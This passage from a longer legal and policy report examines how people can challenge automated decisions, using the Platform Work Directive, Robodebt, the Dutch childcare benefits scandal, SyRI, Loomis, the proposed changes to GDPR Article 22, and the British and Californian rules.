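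The directive doesn't define how carefully the human must decide, so a company might still employ somebody like Jonas to click "confirm". That would be harder to hide, though, because the company must give Karim written reasons no later than the day the block takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with him. If nobody really considered his case, that person could struggle to explain the decision.

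Karim can then request a review, and the company must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the block infringed his rights, the company must correct it or, if it can't, offer adequate compensation.

The company must correct the decision within two weeks of adopting it, not within two weeks of the request for review. If the company blocks Karim on 1 June and he asks for a review on 5 June, it has until 19 June to reply. Read literally, however, the directive requires it to correct the block by 15 June, four days before its reply is due. National legislators would do well to clarify this odd wording.

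Like the GDPR, the directive doesn't suspend the block during the review or require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

The most useful difference for someone in Marta's position is that the rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that an automated system took *or supported*, so a poor human review beforehand doesn't cancel them. They also cover decisions that may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Mike argues that missing out on a single job isn't significant enough for that article, whereas a flag or a lower ranking that affects a worker's future opportunities is. The directive's definition of these systems expressly includes those that price individual assignments.

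#### Protection for overseers and a role for representatives

The directive requires companies to employ enough people to oversee their systems and to give those people the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The AI Act does not expressly give Jonas this protection. The Polish clerks might have changed more results if they had been protected in this way.

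The company must seek the views of workers' representatives in its impact assessment and consult them before it introduces or substantially changes a system. They can bring in an expert, and the company must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country. At least every two years, the company must involve them in an evaluation of how automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, the company must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

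Representatives can also request a review for a worker and go to court on behalf of several workers, in line with national law. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Companies may not punish workers for complaining. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit.

Many drivers could miss out on the main benefits, the rights to an explanation and a review. Article 11, which contains these rights, doesn't apply to "business users", meaning people who sell to consumers through a platform in a commercial or professional capacity. A truly self-employed driver may well fit that description. A 2019 regulation gives business users separate rights to reasons and, on larger platforms, an internal complaints procedure. Article 10, which requires a human being to decide on suspensions, still applies to them. Representatives of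 self-employed people also have fewer rights than workers' representatives.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of it. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

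Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had called on the government to present a draft, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). Some countries may also use the process to loosen their rules. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn of plans to weaken existing labour laws.

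The delay matters to Karim because a directive binds governments, and he generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. If he drives in Berlin, he has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law for now. The Commission has urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the CJEU, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a whistleblower directive.

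### Do challenges succeed, and for whom?

There is little evidence on how often people contest automated decisions. The most relevant figures come from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli describe. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing.

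Among 100 workers, this would mean roughly 30 lost access and 15 of those were later cleared, which suggests many mistaken deactivations. The figures don't show how many of the 30 appealed, how long they waited or how many of the other 15 were also innocent. Neither the GDPR nor the directive protects Texas workers, so the figures are also weak evidence of how well European rights work.

A high success rate could also hide a serious problem. Suppose the bank's software counts paid-off debts as unpaid and wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Fifty of them contest the refusal and 40 win. The bank can report that 80% of challenges succeed, but 960 people still have no loan. If each challenge takes two hours, handling all 50 takes only 100 hours of work, which the bank may find cheaper than repairing the software.

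This is the strongest objection to relying on individual appeals, and Kaminski and Urban largely accept it, since they propose a right to contest in addition to controls on whole systems. Individual challenges can also make those controls work better. If forty people win for the same reason, the bank has strong evidence of a fault that a quarterly audit might have missed.

The law also needs to require the bank to act on that evidence. The Platform Work Directive requires a company that has infringed a worker's rights to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system if appropriate. But it doesn't expressly require the company to reopen similar past decisions. Under the GDPR, the bank would have to correct the debt records of all 1,000 applicants, but most of the refusals would still stand.

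*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a debt advice charity could challenge the treatment of paid-off debts on behalf of all 1,000 applicants, including those who never suspected a mistake. To help the other 960, the remedy would have to require the bank to find them and reconsider their applications, since the bank has their names and addresses and the charity doesn't.

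## What protects people when data protection law falls short?

A public body that uses software to decide about people must also follow administrative, human rights and equality law. Administrative law requires it to have legal authority for what it does, and usually to hear the person and give reasons. Human rights law limits how far it may intrude on private life. Equality law forbids discrimination, and it binds private companies too. These rules apply whether or not a decision was solely automated, so a public body can't escape them by having an employee click "confirm".

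They work slowly, though. In Australia and the Netherlands, people spent years repaying money they didn't owe before anyone stopped it, and some are still waiting for compensation.

### Robodebt: debts without a legal basis

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, spread a person's income from tax records evenly across the fortnights it covered, then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

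Benefits depended on what someone actually earned each fortnight, so the method failed for anyone with irregular earnings. In an invented example, Leah earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats her as having hidden A$13,000 while she was on benefits.

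Leah would have had to prove the software wrong. If she couldn't explain the difference, perhaps because she no longer had her payslips, the department would have decided she owed a debt. It could have taken the money from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

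More human involvement would not have made the debts lawful, because an official who averaged Leah's income by hand would have reached the same wrong figure. Administrative law addresses this by requiring evidence that she owed the money, whether a person or a computer did the calculation. Article 22 also requires a legal basis for some decisions, as the Austrian employment service litigation showed, but only if they are solely automated.

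Beach (2026), approving the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Carney (2026) uses the Royal Commission's figures in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* and counts 526,000 people, so the number of victims is not quite settled. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and their mothers gave evidence to the Commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

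The government was warned early that Robodebt might be unlawful. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that, according to the department, the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that the proposal also falsely described the method of assessing income as unchanged. The wider package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

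#### From the concession to the last payment

Some people challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected income averaging many times. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government went on averaging other people's income. Carney writes that the government gamed this kind of review to avoid accountability, and that the ombudsman's office failed to examine whether the scheme was legal.

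In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. According to Carney, the scheme was unlawful because it used average instead of actual income, made people disprove their debts and had no evidence that could support the debts.

A class action followed. The 2021 settlement required the government to pay A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a more serious allegation, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew about, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the harm. That is much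 harder to prove than a GDPR infringement, and this claim never went to trial.

Two members of the group tried to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The court approved this in June 2026. Of the total, A$475 million is for compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for it, so the average payment is at most A$3,800. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, or submit evidence of a larger loss. Beach expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

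### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax office pays in advance. From 2013 to 2019, the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials received no information about why the model had scored an application as high-risk. They therefore knew that the model had flagged a family but not what to check, a situation that strongly encourages automation bias. The parents had to send in evidence without knowing what the tax office suspected.

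Better-informed officials might not have protected these families, because the tax office also applied a harsh repayment rule. It generally reclaimed the whole benefit if parents couldn't show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that had received €12,000 and underpaid its own share by €200 could have to repay all €12,000.

By 2025 the Dutch authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model did not select all of them, since the tax office also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. But the repayment rule put parents at risk however they were selected.

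Administrative law was long part of the problem, because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the harsh rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but assessing those losses is so slow that redress is still under way.

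The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people whom the office associated with possible fraud. Both fines concerned the ordinary rules on processing data, so neither depended on Article 22. Divided among 40,000 parents, the fines would come to about €160 each, but parents received none of the money, which in effect went from one part of the state to another.

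#### What equality law adds

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of, say, a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. A nationality criterion can do this, because people without Dutch nationality are much more likely to have a foreign background. (Where the law protects nationality itself, the same criterion may also be direct discrimination.)

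Equality law allows people to use statistics about a group, whereas Article 22 deals with a decision about one person. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the tax office had selected parents of foreign origin disproportionately often. It considered the figures strong enough that, when individual parents complained, the tax office would have to prove it had not discriminated against them, and the parents would not have to show what an official was thinking.

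Marta could use equality law against her bank even if Jonas spent an hour on her file. She would first need figures on how the bank treats other people, which she doesn't have. The bank could also try to justify the difference in treatment, for example by showing that its criterion predicts repayment and that no other criterion would work as well while doing less harm. If the software missed her new contract, that is a mistake but probably not discrimination.

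### SyRI and the right to private life

The Dutch government had another system for finding fraud, called SyRI (System Risk Indication). It combined records from different public bodies, including data on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, to find people worth investigating. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

Analysts at a government inspectorate assessed the software's matches before reporting anyone, and the authority that received the report had to investigate before it could cut a benefit. Because people were involved at both points, the state could plausibly argue that Article 22 did not apply.

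Civil society organisations, joined by a trade union, challenged SyRI in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind the system breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court did not decide whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, because the answer made no difference under Article 8.

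Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life only if the law authorises it and it is necessary for a legitimate aim. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. Residents were also not automatically told about reports on them.

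The claimants who challenged SyRI didn't need to establish how many people it had harmed, and nobody did. The main advantage of a human rights challenge is that it can stop a whole system before thousands of people receive a demand for money. Marta, by contrast, can use Article 22 only after a decision about her.

The ruling awarded no compensation and left the legislature free to try again with better safeguards. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and private partners, which critics call "Super SyRI". Australians could not have brought the same challenge to Robodebt, because Australia has no national human rights act. According to Ng (2020), much of the protection of rights in Australia has to come from public law.

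### A secret score in a criminal court

*State v. Loomis* shows how a human decision-maker can weaken these other safeguards too. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before Loomis's hearing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. All three scores indicated a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when explaining the sentence. The program's developer treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program had weighed his answers and criminal record.

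Loomis argued that this violated due process because he could not check whether the scores were accurate, and because they were based on groups of offenders and took his gender into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It noted that he could check the answers and public records the program used. It also reasoned that a judge could weigh the scores against everything else and disregard them. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without them.

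The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to explain what other factors support the sentence. It also required reports to include warnings for judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the program classifies minority offenders.

But a judge needs to know something about a score to weigh it. If Loomis's youth at his first arrest accounted for most of his score, a judge who had already counted that against him would unknowingly count it twice. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings would probably not help much, because they call for scepticism without specifying how much. It also pointed out that judges are under pressure to use such tools.

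The assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the scores is also hard to test, because the judge had already seen them and could not go back to not knowing them. Jonas is in the same position once he has seen the software's mark on Marta's file.

A defender of the ruling could fairly argue for allowing some kind of statistical estimate because judges have always estimated the risk of reoffending, often by instinct, which nobody can inspect either. But this is a poor reason to keep the method secret, since a court could use a program whose factors and weights are public.

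The GDPR would not have helped Loomis even in Europe, because a separate EU directive covers data processing by criminal courts. The French law of 1978 would have helped him more, since it barred judges from relying even partly on an automated profile.

### Reasons, hearings and discretion

Administrative law often entitles people to a hearing before a public body decides against them, and to reasons afterwards. Under Article 22(3), they can usually respond only after the decision. The administrative law duty to hear someone also applies when an official makes the whole decision without automation.

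Robodebt had something that looked like a hearing. The department wrote to people about a difference between their tax records and the income it had on file, and asked them to confirm or update the information. Leah might well have confirmed her annual income of A$26,000 because it was correct, without knowing that the software would spread it over the whole year. A hearing does little to protect people who don't know how the authority reached its claim. Some Dutch parents had a similar problem in 2019, when they asked the tax office for their files and received blacked-out pages.

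Even a proper hearing is a limited safeguard. A court may leave the decision in place if hearing the person could not have changed it. These duties mostly bind public bodies, so Marta can't rely on them against a private bank.

Administrative law also requires officials to use discretion case by case. If a statute lets an official decide whether to waive a debt, the official must consider the individual case and may not apply a fixed policy to everyone. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, warns that software can restrict discretion unlawfully by applying preset criteria inflexibly. This rule could help someone whom Article 22 doesn't protect because a person was involved in the decision. For example, a clerk who reads every file but adopts the computer's score as a matter of policy may have acted unlawfully.

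The rule does not help where the law leaves no discretion, as with adding up someone's income. A legislature can also authorise software to make the decision. In that case, OPC expects the law to name a responsible person by position, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. If software rejects 3,000 applications overnight, the law may treat the head of the department as having made all 3,000 decisions. Applicants then know who is accountable, even though nobody has looked at their cases.

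### Why did relief take so long?

| | Start | Court ruling | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | Last payments expected by July 2028 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model) | October 2019 (repayment rule) | Still under way |
| SyRI | 2014 | February 2020 | None |
| Loomis | 2013 (sentence) | 2016, against Loomis | None |

Courts can work faster than this. Carney recalls a 1977 dispute over the refusal of unemployment payments during the summer break, in which Australia's High Court reached an equivalent ruling within months. That was before the reforms meant to make it easier to challenge the government.

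Robodebt lasted longer partly because the government could lose case after case without having to stop the scheme, and partly because the documents showing what officials knew came out only through a public inquiry. In the Dutch parents' case, the highest court ruled against them. The SyRI claimants won less than two years after starting their case, probably because they challenged the legislation directly and didn't have to argue about anyone's benefits. Even so, authorities had been able to use SyRI since 2014.

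A court order that suspends a suspect system while the case continues would prevent more harm than compensation ten years later. But if the system turns out to be lawful, the suspension may leave the government unable to recover money that people really do owe. For a debt that is already three years old, waiting another six months seems reasonable. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a similar pause for individuals, with the benefits agency generally stopping recovery of a debt while someone disputes it.

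### What Australia has changed since

The Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The Commission suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems.

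More than three years later, the framework doesn't exist. The government consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed developing it as a task for the Attorney-General. The framework is meant to cover federal agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a bank like Marta's. For now, agencies rely on separate provisions in different laws. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions, some without any safeguards.

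People also need to know that an agency uses such a system. In research published in January 2026, Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision, so it could cover cases that the GDPR's information duties on solely automated decisions miss. But a general privacy policy won't explain how the department calculated Leah's debt.

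Carney tests the reforms by imagining a lawful scheme with all of Robodebt's other faults, and concludes that individuals can now get mistakes in their own cases corrected, but that little would stop a harmful system as a whole. Only a ruling on the law ended Robodebt, so a lawful equivalent might have continued until the government changed.

Australia has since had a fairly similar real case. In November 2025 the government made a tool compulsory for deciding how much support older people receive at home. Trained assessors visit people and enter information about them, and the tool assigns a funding level. The assessors could not override it, even if someone's health had worsened and the tool reduced their support. iTnews reports that the health department received 834 requests for internal review. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the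 system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

That is about 14 months after the tool became compulsory, much faster than with Robodebt. It happened through complaints, the Ombudsman and pressure from the Senate, without a court ruling, so Carney may be slightly too pessimistic about what can stop a lawful but harmful system. But the remedy is narrow. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) criticises it for covering only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care. Chaney's bill, introduced in September 2026, would require human oversight of all high-risk government decisions, a power to override them and a right to fast review.

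By contrast, the government's own disability insurance bill would let computers make decisions that require discretion or evaluative judgment. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warns that people would find it harder to have those decisions reviewed. If parliament passes the bill, someone who loses disability support could no longer argue that the law required a human to exercise that judgment.

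## Should automated decisions be banned with exceptions or allowed with safeguards?

Legislators can forbid automated decisions and list exceptions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Or they can allow such decisions and let people ask for human review afterwards, as Britain has done for most decisions since February 2026. The European Commission wants to loosen the EU's ban, and several laws in the Americas mix the two designs.

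The choice between a ban with exceptions and permission with safeguards determines who has to act first. Suppose a company wants its software to reject 7,000 applicants before anyone reads their forms. Under a ban, the company needs an exception before it uses the software, and without one every rejection is unlawful, even if nobody complains. If the law allows automated decisions, the company can go ahead, and an applicant who suspects a mistake has to complain.

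The choice also affects what a company gains from a human review that is only nominal. A company that gets away with one avoids the whole ban if the law prohibits automated decisions, but only the safeguards if the law allows them. Companies should therefore have less reason to fake a review where automated decisions are allowed, but they also have less reason to arrange a real one before the decision.

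### The Commission's rewrite of Article 22

The Commission proposed its changes on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, shows the Commission's wording alongside the member states' edits. The Commission's version replaces people's "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

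AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. The new sentence alone wouldn't do that, because it allows automated decisions only in the same three cases that were exceptions to the ban. Dropping the word "right" could still matter in court, because someone who sues under Article 79 has to show that the company infringed her rights.

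More importantly, the Commission added to the contract exception that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

At present, a company has a weaker case for automating a decision if a human could make it. The Working Party tells controllers in its guidelines to consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. It accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, because people couldn't realistically do it. The CJEU also reads "necessary" strictly elsewhere in the GDPR. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists.

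If a small bank received 40 loan applications a week, Jonas could review them all in 20 hours, at half an hour each, so the bank would struggle to show that it needs software to decide alone. Under the Commission's text, it wouldn't matter that Jonas has the time, and Austria's data protection authority would have had no reason to work out how many employees the energy supplier would need to check every application by hand.

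It is unclear what "necessary" would still rule out. A bank has to assess whether Marta can repay before it lends to her. If that makes an automated decision necessary, almost any automated decision on a loan application would qualify. On a narrower reading, the bank would still have to show that its software suits the purpose and uses no more data than it needs. This reading has some support in the explanatory recital, where the Commission tells companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. But that test compares automated solutions only with each other, not with a decision by Jonas.

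A reasonable argument for the change is that a bank that can openly automate decisions has less need to pretend that Jonas made them. An openly automated refusal may also be better for Marta than a nominal review, because it would give her the rights to an explanation and a human review.

The argument is incomplete, though. The Commission's text makes it easier for a bank to admit that a decision is automated, but the bank could still avoid offering those rights if nobody detected that its human review was nominal. The text also affects people whose applications someone now reads properly, because their bank could stop reading them.

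### From the regulators' opinion to the member states' mandate

In a joint opinion published on 11 February 2026, the EU's data protection regulators broadly supported simpler rules but worried that key changes could narrow people's rights and create legal uncertainty, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* (2026). SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) also reports "serious concerns" about the proposed changes to the GDPR.

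The proposal then went through several drafts in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate. The first draft dropped the Commission's version of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this in March. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the "architecture of Article 22" among the core parts of the GDPR that the draft left unchanged, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the attempt to weaken the article as "no longer present".

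Part of the earlier proposal returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second draft, says that several governments had asked for a compromise on Article 22. The compromise kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the wording that frames it as a right. But it added a recital under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision instead.

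Recitals aren't binding, but courts still use them, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA. If a bank's lawyer can cite a recital saying that a human alternative doesn't matter, a court may well interpret "necessary" more loosely than the CJEU did in the Meta case. The compromise therefore protects the structure of Article 22 better than it protects people who rely on a narrow contract exception.

By May, the draft recital also restated the right not to be subject to automated decisions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The June draft moves the three exceptions into the first paragraph of Article 22 and keeps people's rights to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Its recital repeats that a company may automate a decision that "could also be taken by a human".

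The June draft would excuse some businesses, such as a craftsman with a handful of clients, from telling people things they can be expected to know already. As a small further protection, this exemption wouldn't cover businesses that make automated decisions under Article 22.

The governments appear to have considered the change to Article 22 minor. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from 11 June, lists 17 ways the draft simplifies the rules on data protection and cookies, and Article 22 isn't among them. The note also records that many governments regretted the lack of an impact assessment. Without one, nobody has estimated how many decisions companies would automate if it no longer mattered that a human could make them.

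Ambassadors agreed the mandate on 21 October, after failing to do so on 7 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The last changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. The governments negotiated for four months after the June draft, so the final wording on Article 22 may differ from that draft. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

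Much of the later criticism concerned a different article. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the agreed text would make using personal data "in the context of AI" almost automatically lawful.

#### What happens in Parliament

The European Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations on a final text can't begin without one. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, noyb judged that 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP group would weaken privacy.

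Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, so this one will miss the deadline. Ireland, which negotiated the mandate, will have handed the Council presidency to Lithuania by February. Until Parliament and the Council agree and the new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies in full.

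### What business groups and civil society want

Business groups mostly want the Commission's original text or something close to it. They argue that companies need to know they may automate a decision if they meet Article 22's conditions, without having to prove that no employee could have made it. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that the package has taken a step in completely the wrong direction. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), from the marketing industry's federation FEDMA, urges governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick agreement.

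The current test produces some odd results. An energy supplier with 6,000 applications a month is allowed to automate its credit checks because reading all the applications would take 3,000 hours. A competitor with 60 applications could read them in 30 hours, so it is probably not allowed to automate. The smaller company then has to pay for work that the larger one can avoid, although both make the same decision about the same kind of customer.

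But at the smaller company, a person looks at each customer's application before refusing it, which takes 30 hours a month. A necessity test is meant to secure this kind of review. If the difference between the companies seems unfair, legislators could also remove it by requiring the larger supplier to have someone check its refusals.

Businesses can also question whether the human alternative is any better, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment performed no better than chance. But those professionals had no documents to check, so their results are a weak reason to abandon prior review altogether.

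EDRi (2026) fears that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first is plausible, because a company that no longer has to justify automation will often choose the cheaper option. The second is already a problem under the present law, as the Uber case showed, and keeping the strict necessity test wouldn't solve it.

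Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for data protection, denies that the Commission is lowering standards. "Simplification for the European Commission does not mean deregulation", he said in November, as quoted in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the contract exception. If a bank could lawfully automate a decision that it now has to leave to Jonas, the standard would be lower for anyone who wanted him to decide.

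The package could also affect self-employed drivers, some of whom rely on the 2019 regulation to get an explanation when a platform suspends them. The Commission proposed to repeal that regulation. The April note from the Council of the EU lists the regulation's rules on contract terms and rankings among those to keep indefinitely, but not its rules on suspensions.

### Britain allows most automated decisions

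Britain kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026.

- Article 22A defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.
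- Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, even in part. A company may automate them only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law calls for the decision *and* there is a substantial public interest.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The company must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
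- Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations, including on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which further safeguards companies need.

A British bank that wants its software to refuse loans therefore no longer needs an exception, provided it doesn't use sensitive data. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Legitimate interests are often enough, though they were never enough on their own under the old Article 22. The bank can't use the new category of "recognised legitimate interests" for this, because that category covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which organisations don't have to do the usual balancing of interests.

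Article 22A's definition of solely automated decisions is an improvement, because the EU's GDPR has no test for human involvement. The article's mention of profiling is also useful, because Marta's refusal rests almost entirely on a score, so a British bank would find it harder to argue that Jonas's click was meaningful. But the article doesn't specify how much time, knowledge or authority a reviewer needs.

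The regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the reform, fills some of this gap. Under it, reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. These criteria are close to the Working Party's. In 2026 the regulator consulted on guidance for the new articles.

The minister could use this power to strengthen or weaken protection. Regulations might state that a reviewer who never opens the file isn't meaningfully involved, which would settle Jonas's case quickly. A later government might decide that a brief check of the score is enough. Parliament has to approve such regulations, but they attract much less attention than a new act.

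British law has another weakness for people scored by a credit agency. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it. A scoring company could argue that it only supplies information and that the lender alone decides. If Jonas then gives the file a genuine but careless look, Marta may have no right to a review from either the scoring company or the lender.

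Unlike the EU's Article 22(3), the British safeguards expressly cover decisions authorised by law. Neither Britain nor the EU sets a specific deadline for the review or requires a reviewer from outside the organisation.

### California lets people opt out, with large exceptions

California's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" also allow automation. Rijo reports that the state's privacy regulator finalised them on 24 July 2025 and another state office approved them in September. The duties apply from 1 January 2027.

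The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They don't apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Jonas fails this test if he only clicks "confirm". But a reviewer who glances at the file might claim to have analysed it, and the rules don't mention time, targets or pressure from managers. The rules are still more specific than the text of the GDPR or the British act, and a company can read them without looking up separate guidance.

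An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that was a key factor in the outcome. The regulator removed this during the consultation. EU legislators had made much the same choice when they dropped "predominantly" from the draft of Article 22. Under both sets of rules, a decision that depends heavily on a score is not covered if a person also considers it properly.

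A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it on them. They can then opt out, which means telling the business not to use the technology to make the decision. Two exceptions matter most for job applicants:

- The business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. That reviewer must consider what the applicant submits.
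- An employer can refuse it without offering an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

The second exception could remove most of the protection in hiring, because the company makes the first judgment about its own software. Priya's employer would say that its filter assesses whether applicants can do the job. An applicant could answer that a filter that wrongly rejects 560 people doesn't work, but she would need to know that 559 others had been wrongly rejected too.

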